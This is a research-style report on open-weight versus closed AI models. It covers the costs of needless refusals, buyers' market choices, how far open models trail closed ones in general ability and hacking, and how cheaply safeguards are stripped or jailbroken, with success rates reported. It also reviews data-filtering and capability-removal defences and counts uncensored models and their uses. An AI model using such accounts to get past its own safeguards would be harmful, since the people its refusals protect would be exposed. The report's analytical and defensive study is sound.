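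Average refusal rates can hide most of the cost of needless refusals. In an invented example, a company sends a model 100,000 harmless requests in a year, and the model refuses 100 of them, or 0.1 per cent. Office staff send 99,000 of the requests and have 10 refused. The security team sends the other 1,000 and has 90 refused, or about one in eleven. A model that rarely refuses office staff can therefore be close to unusable for the security team. If each refusal wastes five minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, all 100 cost only $500, but a refusal that blocks a job altogether costs whatever the job was worth.

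Developers have also found alternatives to a flat refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so users got a less capable answer instead of none. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a leading index of model ability scores Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol with such fallbacks in place, so the scores already reflect any performance lost to them on the index's questions. The top four models on that index in September 2026 were all closed. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, at 60 per cent of the price. A buyer who cares only about ability therefore gets the developer's safeguards even if he doesn't want them.

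### What buyers choose

The most detailed study of what buyers choose is *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from one account. Nagle and Yue recorded each model's daily use and price from May to September 2025 and matched these with its scores on independent tests. OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market for paid access to language models. Companies in this market count use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

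Closed models had about 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average in the summer of 2025, against $0.23 for open models. The difference in ability was much smaller, with open models scoring about 90 per cent as well as closed ones on GPQA, weighted by use. Open models were also catching up faster. They took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score in early 2025, down from 27 in early 2024.

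Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that were both worse and more expensive than an available open one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 67 per cent on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million tokens, while an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 75 per cent and cost $0.18. GPT-4.1 was still used far more. If everyone using such closed models had switched to the better, cheaper open ones, average prices would have fallen by about 70 per cent and average scores would have risen by 14 per cent. Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, assuming that OpenRouter's customers are typical. Among models with similar prices and test scores, they estimate that open ones were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed ones, though some versions of the calculation are not statistically significant.

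Much of the pattern in tokens that suggests buyers willingly pay an enormous premium was gone within a year. The investor Tunguz found that open-weight models had more than two thirds of the tokens on the same platform by June 2026. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a similar service for software already in use by customers, shows their share rising from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives 56 per cent for August.

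Larger companies moved to open-weight models later. The software company Databricks publishes an index based on the traffic of its business customers, more than 10,000 organisations according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of these customers' tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found a slower rise, from 11 to 19 per cent of companies' use in a year (*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, 2026).

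| Source | Whose use | Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter customers | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter customers | June 2026 | 69% | not given |
| Vercel | Vercel customers | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Kitson | Vercel customers | August 2026 | 56% | not given |
| Menlo Ventures | US companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
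| Blake | Databricks customers | November 2026 | 31% | not given |

Open models' share of spending has hardly changed, and Menlo Ventures concludes that "money follows capability", but the difference in prices alone could explain this. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, gives average prices from Menlo's report, which draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers: $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models have 19 per cent of the tokens at those prices, they account for about 4 per cent of spending. A company that used open models for half its work would still send most of its money to closed suppliers.

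Token counts are also a poor measure of how many buyers there are. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter by November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025, and that agents may reread their own work hundreds of times to finish one task. A few heavy users who give routine steps to a cheap model can greatly change the token total.

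Counts of companies show a smaller change. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in live use in June. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending. Among firms that buy AI, 6.1 per cent paid for a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Adoption may grow further. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of the 259 executives who answered a question from the consultancy Capgemini expect to use open-weight models more.

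### Is safety what they are paying for?

Nagle and Yue list about ten possible reasons why buyers stay with closed models, but cannot separate their effects. The list includes safety and alignment, as qualities that standard tests may miss, along with writing style and fewer invented facts. Companies that have tuned their software to one model's behavior would have to redo that work if they switched. Buyers can also hold an established supplier to account in court. Some buyers worry about models from China, or wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. Others have not noticed that a better and cheaper open model exists.

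Habit probably explains a fair amount of why buyers pay more for closed models. Nagle and Yue found that some of the users they studied could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model, and a preference for safety is unlikely to explain why they didn't. Differences in quality that the tests miss may explain more. *What comes next with open models*, an Interconnects newsletter article on the open-weight market, argues that many of the most impressive recent gains of closed models over open ones don't show up on public tests. A company may pay eight times as much for a closed model because it finishes the job more often.

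Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, but its growth does not clearly show that buyers pay for safety. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that the company's share of what companies spend on direct access to models rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year. Menlo attributes this to the strength of the models, and more money goes to coding than to any other application it measures. The rankings also vary by source. An older a16z survey of corporate technology chiefs, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent.

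The reasons companies give for choosing open-weight models rarely concern safeguards. Fortune lists lower prices, the freedom to adapt a model and more control over data. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviews a software executive who wants lower costs and faster answers, and who also worries that an AI company might launch a product that competes with his own. Kulp adds that open-weight models are still far from the norm in large companies but are more popular in highly regulated industries, where buyers are closely supervised and unlikely to be criminals.

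Part of the price gap that looks like brand loyalty may still be payment for safety, because buyers who can't check safety themselves may rely on a well-known name and a supplier they can sue. But refusals mostly protect people other than the customer, and the customer's right to sue does little for them.

The market shares would also look much the same whether or not buyers were willing to pay a modest premium for safety. A 2 per cent premium on $1.86 is less than 4 cents, while the gap between closed and open prices in 2025 was $1.63.

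Open versus closed is also the wrong comparison, because most open-weight models on these platforms come from companies that gave them some safeguards. A firm that switches to one hasn't chosen an unaligned model. Nagle and Yue leave out models that users have retrained and can't see models that run on private machines, so they miss the use of models whose safeguards have been removed.

A fair test would offer buyers two models with the same ability, brand and support that differ only in what they refuse and how often they do damage. The researcher would raise the price of the safer model until buyers switched. Buyers would have to spend real money, because people tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. The researcher would also have to price needless refusals separately, since a buyer might pay for fewer accidents and also pay to avoid those refusals. The closest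 real-world comparison is between an open-weight model and the same model with its safeguards removed. Both are free to download and do about equally well on broad exams, so anyone who picks the altered one probably wants it to answer requests the original would refuse.

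## How capable are open models, and how well do their safeguards hold?

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't make it more capable, so an actor who wants an unaligned model can do little better than the best open-weight model available. How much capability they give up depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag in time, by looking up when a closed model first matched an open model's score on a test.

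### The lag on general tests

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that several leading open models were two to six months behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, whose developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

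The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) gets a similar figure from its own index of many tests. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the average was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings.

Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models. Closed models were doubling this length every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). Open models were doubling it every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if both trends continued.

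The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a longer lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by that spring, about eight months behind. It treats models like students who sit the same exams. If a model has capability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the model answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

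A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, placing them all on one scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek's open model scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

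DeepSeek's own test results suggested that the same model was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA, a published science exam, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to advertise.

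The longer estimates are probably a better guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar problems. But CAISI's estimate has also fallen. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released by a Beijing company in June, level with a closed model from six months earlier. All these figures fit the International AI Safety Report's estimate of less than a year, which NPR cites.

### Hacking and biology

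A model's general score is a poor guide to the few skills that worry developers most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking in two ways. It gives models 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. It also has them attack simulated computer networks from start to finish without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

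AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated attacks, it matched only closed models from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

The lag may be longer on long tasks because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. A hypothetical model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 32 steps in a row 72 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, it does so only 38 per cent of the time. AISI can't tell whether the open models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. It also considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

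A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, but during those months two closed models made some of the largest advances AISI had observed. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 and completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. But Kimi K3 did not gain the most serious kind of control over its target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 of them on average.

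Open models matched those advances later in the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the open Kimi model about equal to the closed Claude model, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, an August successor to GLM-5.2.

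| Test | Measured by | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release |
| General index | Epoch AI | Best models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | Best models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General, with unpublished tests | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| General, with unpublished tests | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
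| Hacking, several tests | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, simulated attacks | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking index | Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking, simulated attacks | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |

The table doesn't clearly show whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a wider gap in hacking could arise because some open models learn partly from the answers of closed ones, though nobody has established this.

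There seems to be no comparable figure for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be applied to other subjects.

For an offender, the gap may be smaller than any of these numbers. CAISI and AISI tested the latest American models with the outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on, which may refuse to help with a crime. Unless the offender can find a jailbreak that works, a closed model that refuses is less useful to him than an open model from five months earlier that complies.

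### What a lone user can run

The best open models are too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, as in the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI ran, the parameters alone fill about 700 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end home graphics card has about 32. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would still leave 350 gigabytes and might make the model less accurate.

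A user can rent the hardware instead, as CAISI did. Renting a model through its developer's own service is cheap. AISI estimates that, at list prices, one attempt at a simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models of similar capability. But someone who wants an altered version generally has to rent and set up whole machines, which takes more money and skill. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that a large platform selling access to 529 models offered only one that was uncensored.

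Most people who want an uncensored model at home use a small one. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about 8 billion parameters, which fits on many home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A security executive told NPR that people can now make and run an altered model on a $400 laptop, though this is presumably true only of small models.

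A criminal group or a government can therefore use models roughly as capable as the best public ones were several months ago, and a person with a good home computer can use models roughly as capable as the best were a year ago. Because the field moves so fast, these delays leave a large gap in capability. The gap matters less for simple jobs such as writing scam emails, which small models already do well enough.

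### How easily the safeguards come off

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't filter or monitor what people do with their own copies. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can undo that. This training teaches the model to decline requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so whoever removes the refusals doesn't have to teach it anything new.

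Removing a model's safeguards has become cheap and fast. In 2024 one team removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, according to Sokhansanj. By early 2026 software had automated the job, and NPR reports that it can take as little as a few minutes.

Some open models need little alteration to help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to develop an attack when the request gave no criminal purpose. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but CAISI, a government body, also found that safeguards barely hindered its testers.

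Sokhansanj measured how often altered models comply with unsafe requests. He searched Hugging Face for names and descriptions that suggest weakened safeguards and found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download models. He chose 20 altered models from different families and sizes, and five unaltered ones, and gave each 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as crime, election disinformation and evading regulations. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched his own on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

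The unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests on average and the altered ones with 80.0 per cent. Size made little difference, since some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. Although they are called "uncensored", the altered models failed to comply with one request in five on average. Some of those failures were nonsense answers or technical errors, which Sokhansanj counted as refusals.

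A model that answers a harmful request may still be of little use to an offender. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and did not test whether any answer would work. An altered model could comply fully with a request for instructions for making a poison, yet help the offender little because two of the eight steps were wrong. Small models are especially likely to make such mistakes because they store less information. Some of the study's requests also concern rules specific to China or the European Union, so an answer counted as unsafe may be lawful where the user lives.

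The evidence is better for hacking, because testers can check whether an attack works. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that a browser maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 in computing power. No similar test measures how much an altered model would improve a would-be poisoner's chances.

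### Attempts to make safeguards last

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer could try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. A simple program looked for suspicious terms, and in one version another AI model reviewed the documents it flagged. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

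The filtered models did badly on questions related to biological threats but did no measurably worse on other subjects. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood this more than ten times as well as models with the best earlier safeguards. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in the original training, so a state with its own computing centre could retrain them on far more.

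However careful the filtering, a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the request, for example through a search tool. A second kind of safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, helped against this. But attacks that combined retraining with supplied information beat every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Building a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge that most users never need, so a developer can leave it out with little effect on the model's usefulness. But a scam email requires only ordinary writing, and defenders need much of the same computer security knowledge as attackers, so filtering all of that out would make the model much less useful. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded.

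A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training is finished. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), who work for the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can remove such an ability at that point. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as geographical facts and skill in the programming language Perl. To succeed, an edit had to make the model do badly on the removed subject under every attack within an opponent's means and however the question was asked, while leaving related abilities almost intact.

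None of the methods met it in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model edited to refuse geography questions declined all 159 in the test. When Proud and Fram showed it a short list of possible answers that included the right one, it chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent before the edit. The edited model had clearly not forgotten the facts, though an attacker would have gained little in this case because the small model that drew up the lists was about as accurate by itself.

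When Proud and Fram edited the whole network to remove the model's skill at Perl, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In most of the runs where they tried to stop in time, the model got worse at a related programming language before it had lost Perl. Edits to a single layer did less damage to other skills, but the model regained at least half of the lost skill after seeing eight examples.

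Even a successful edit can be partly undone when the developer saves the finished model, because developers often store weights at lower precision than they train them, and rounding can erase small changes. Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training can't by itself justify releasing a dangerous model's weights. They add that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make recovery expensive, and filtering seems the more promising method, at least for biology.

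### What a lag of months means for the claim

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open model gains it five months later, in June. Soon afterwards, people who can afford the hardware can have an altered version without safeguards, and by the following January a model with this ability may run on a home computer. This would happen even if 95 per cent of buyers had paid for the safer model throughout, though their choice would affect how many people use the altered version.

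Anthropic tried to use this delay when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues judged that by September GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could also build complete attacks by itself. So the organisations had about five months to fix the flaws.

Buyers could change this only by influencing what developers publish. One capable developer that keeps publishing weights can supply everyone. The lag would lengthen only if the leading open developers stopped publishing, fell behind or left dangerous abilities out of their models.

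## Who downloads and builds on models without safeguards?

Nobody has counted the people who use models with their safeguards removed, because a model on a private machine leaves no record that researchers can inspect. Researchers have instead counted the altered models published, their downloads, and the applications built on them. The three main studies all come from security specialists, who treat such models mainly as tools of crime, though their data are more mixed.

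### Three counts of altered models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The AI security company searched the platform for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. It found 17,727 pages. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30 per cent as false matches. It classed 3,471 of the rest as original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, 547 as blends of several models, and 8,164 as copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. The remaining 178 were datasets.

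At least 1,055 accounts published original altered models, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after software automated the work in late 2025. Publishers favour models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so much of the evidence about who uses altered models concerns small models that are well behind the frontier.

Many altered models aren't labelled as such, so for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues looked at what each model was made from. A model trained on conversations with every refusal removed, for example, probably won't refuse much. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets, mapped how they descended from one another, and trained a neural network to predict whether a model was uncensored from the status of its relatives. The network labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. As a check, the researchers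 put 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The uncensored models answered 69 per cent of the requests, compared with 23 per cent for the others.

The simplest count comes from ThreatDown, a company that sells security services, in its press release *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026). Its researchers listed every public model on Hugging Face with one of five words, such as "uncensored", in its name. They found 15,865 uploads, or 6,644 distinct models after merging duplicates. They didn't test how any of the models behaved, so the count depends on how publishers named them.

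| Study | Data up to | What counts | Models, with copies | Models, without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Any model without effective safeguards, including base models | 11,598 | 2,951 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed | 12,182 | 4,018 (3,471 originals and 547 blends) |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models with one of five words in the name | 15,865 | 6,644 |

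ThreatDown's total is the highest partly because it is the most recent. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* reports, from the same research, that people published about three times as many such models in the second quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025.

### Why downloads are not users

ThreatDown also counted more than 22 million downloads of its 6,644 models in the 30 days to July 4, 2026, an average of about 3,300 per model. The number of people who downloaded them could be far smaller than the number of downloads.

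Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains how the platform counts downloads. The platform counts every request for certain files, even if the request only asks for a file's details and never fetches it. For the compressed format that many people use at home, it counts each file separately. Most people take only one file, but someone who copies a whole page with twelve versions of a model adds twelve downloads.

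Automated software also adds downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the company's internal records for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They found that outdated programs keep loading old models that nobody then meaningfully uses. One widely used program for running models also downloads the same small model in its routine tests. To limit such distortions, Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, and for many purposes they ignore models more than a year old. ThreatDown used the public figures, which have neither correction. Even with the daily limit, a machine that fetches one model every morning would add 30 downloads a month.

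According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, publishers on its most expensive plan can use logs of individual requests to study who downloads their models. The public figures don't include this information, and SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* notes that ThreatDown's census doesn't show how many people downloaded anything. The month's total of about 22 million downloads would mean 4.4 million users if the average user accounted for five, but only 220,000 if the average was 100.

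Download counts can also understate use, because a single download can supply a website with thousands of visitors. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms, where Hugging Face doesn't count downloads. Among the applications that 10a Labs studied, 43 per cent mention a separate library of ready-to-run models in their instructions, and only 14 per cent mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

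Download totals for uncensored models depend heavily on how "uncensored" is defined. The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Five of the ten most downloaded are base models, including the most popular, which has almost 20 million downloads. Together, these five account for about 28 per cent of all the downloads. Base models have no safeguards to remove, and developers commonly train them further for their own purposes, which may include adding safeguards. More than a quarter of the downloads are therefore no evidence that people want a model altered to stop refusing.

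ThreatDown avoids this problem by counting only models whose names advertise missing safeguards. It calls these models "malicious AI", but its census doesn't show what anyone did with them. In the same release, it reports that criminal AI services mostly resell access to mainstream models, so its findings give little reason to think that criminals account for most of the 22 million downloads.

### What people build

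Applications are better evidence of purpose than downloads, because developers usually describe what their software is for. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards.

| Function | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | about 608 | 37% |
| Document processing | about 263 | 16% |
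| Cybersecurity tools | 257 | 16% |
| Erotic role-play | 76 | 5% |
| Erotic storytelling | 16 | 1% |
| Malware generators | 9 | under 1% |
| Everything else, including coding tools | about 414 | 25% |

10a Labs also sorted the applications by intent. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as harmless. A program that uses an altered model to summarise court files, because the original refuses to process descriptions of murders, would presumably count as ambiguous.

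At least 145 of the 411 malicious applications must be something other than hacking tools, because the table lists only 266 cybersecurity tools and malware generators, and some of the cybersecurity tools surely serve people who test their own systems. Some of the other malicious applications may be used for fraud, but the definition is broad enough to include erotic or offensive chatbots that are lawful in many countries.

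The figures also depend on a single pass by an AI classifier. Nobody at 10a Labs checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search covered only public code, and GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per query, which probably led the company to miss many Chinese and Japanese applications. Criminals and businesses both have reasons to keep their code private, so the public sample could make the criminal share look either too small or too large.

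Lin and colleagues did a similar search in 2025 and got a very different result. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 code repositories and found 229 applications that used an uncensored model. They judged most of these benign and 14 (6 per cent) malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, not hacking.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 6 and 25 per cent. Lin and colleagues searched only for the names of models, while 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications, which would turn up more programs that advertise a harmful purpose. Lin and colleagues also counted software built on ordinary base models, which would tend to lower the malicious share. Many of the applications in the later study are new, since developers were publishing 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, up from about 30 in mid-2024. Human readers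 may also be more lenient than GPT-5. Measuring how much each difference matters would require a sample that both teams have classified.

### Is erotic role-play a crime?

Lin and colleagues also looked for websites and apps that run on uncensored models. They found 853 services that advertised uncensored AI and confirmed that 52 of them used such a model. Of those 52, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered erotic storytelling. Some offered more than one of these.

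They classed 43 of the 52 as malicious, or 83 per cent. But they counted erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, alongside hacking and writing malicious code. Without the two erotic categories, the malicious share falls to 10 out of 52, or 19 per cent. They also took some of the services from two directories that list only erotic chatbots, which makes the erotic share larger.

Neither percentage is an exact measure of crime. Erotic fiction about adults is lawful in many countries, but some erotic role-play involves children, which is a serious crime in many places. One service in the study had more than 14,000 active users, some of whom paid between $20 and $100 a month. Journalists reported that prompts on it described child sexual abuse. The operator banned such prompts and began to remove them, and some users then looked for ways around the ban. A service whose main purpose is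 lawful can therefore still serve some offenders, and classifying the service as a whole doesn't show how many.

The most common purpose in publishers' descriptions and tags for the 11,598 models was uncensored content in general, at 44 per cent. About 30 per cent of the models had descriptions or tags that mentioned erotic role-play, and under 4 per cent had ones that mentioned offensive hacking. Publishers may hide criminal purposes, since Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its rules, but many evidently expect an audience that wants sexual fiction.

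The same researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and only 32 concerned uncensored models. That is far fewer than the thousands of models on Hugging Face, though the count would leave out sellers who don't say which model their product uses.

### A bound on the criminal share

The 10a Labs figures can at least show how many of the ambiguous applications would have to be criminal for the claim to hold. Suppose that all 411 explicitly malicious applications are criminal, and that a fraction q of the ambiguous ones are too. Ambiguous applications are 75 per cent of the total, so the criminal share is

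0.25 + 0.75q

The criminal share of the applications is between 25 per cent, if none of the ambiguous ones are criminal, and 100 per cent, if all of them are. If a tenth of the ambiguous applications are criminal, the share is 32.5 per cent. Criminal applications are a majority only if at least 411 of the 1,232 ambiguous ones (just over a third) are criminal.

A third seems high for a group that includes hundreds of chatbots and document tools. For example, if the group includes all of the roughly 263 document-processing tools and none of them is criminal, more than 42 per cent of the other ambiguous applications would have to be criminal.

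The explicitly malicious group may also contain misclassified applications, or software that is distasteful but lawful. If only a fraction p of it is criminal, the criminal share becomes 0.25p + 0.75q. A criminal majority then requires q to be above 40 per cent if p is 80 per cent, and above 50 per cent if p is 50 per cent. On the public evidence, criminals probably didn't write most of these applications, but the ambiguous group is too uncertain to rule out a criminal majority.

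### From applications to people

The majority of applications may not have the majority of users, because some applications have thousands of users and others have only the person who wrote them. If a quarter of the applications were criminal, they would have most of the users if they averaged more than three times as many users as the rest.

The only public clue to popularity is the number of stars, a kind of bookmark that GitHub users give to projects they like. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars, or seven each on average. One group of 109 applications (7 per cent), all built on models from the same publisher, has 4,264 of the stars (37 per cent). 10a Labs associates this group particularly with Chinese-language chat. A tool advertised to criminal hackers has 201 stars, while the most popular erotic chatbot has 81. 10a Labs doesn't give separate totals for malicious and ambiguous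 applications, so readers can't check whether the malicious ones are three times as popular.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of use. At least 110 of the applications mention Telegram, a messaging service where one person can run a chatbot for many others, few of whom would visit GitHub. Users also don't always share the developer's purpose. A security researcher may install a criminal tool to study it, and a fraudster may use a general chatbot to write emails. Many people who download an altered model probably open it in an ordinary chat program and never publish any code, so they appear in neither study of applications.

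### What people do with open models

OpenRouter, whose market data appeared earlier, can see which models its customers use, not only which ones developers publish. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Role-play, such as interactive stories and games with invented characters, made up about 52 per cent of the tokens that went through open-weight models. Programming came second, with 15 to 20 per cent.

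OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25 per cent of requests, and the researchers didn't read any conversations. The requests came from customers who had agreed to the classification in return for a discount, which people with something to hide presumably turned down. The classifier sorts requests by topic, so it might count a fraudulent email as business writing. The data therefore can't show how many users are criminals.

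Most role-play doesn't need an uncensored model either. Nearly 60 per cent of role-play tokens across open and closed models went to role-playing games, 15.6 per cent to writers' resources and 15.4 per cent to adult content. If open models have the same mix, adult role-play accounts for about 8 per cent of their tokens. Closed models handled around 70 per cent of role-play in May 2025 and still had about 42 per cent in the autumn, so many of these users were content with a model that refuses some things. Aubakirova and colleagues think that open models' lighter content filters are part of their appeal, but they can't separate this from the effect of lower prices in their data.

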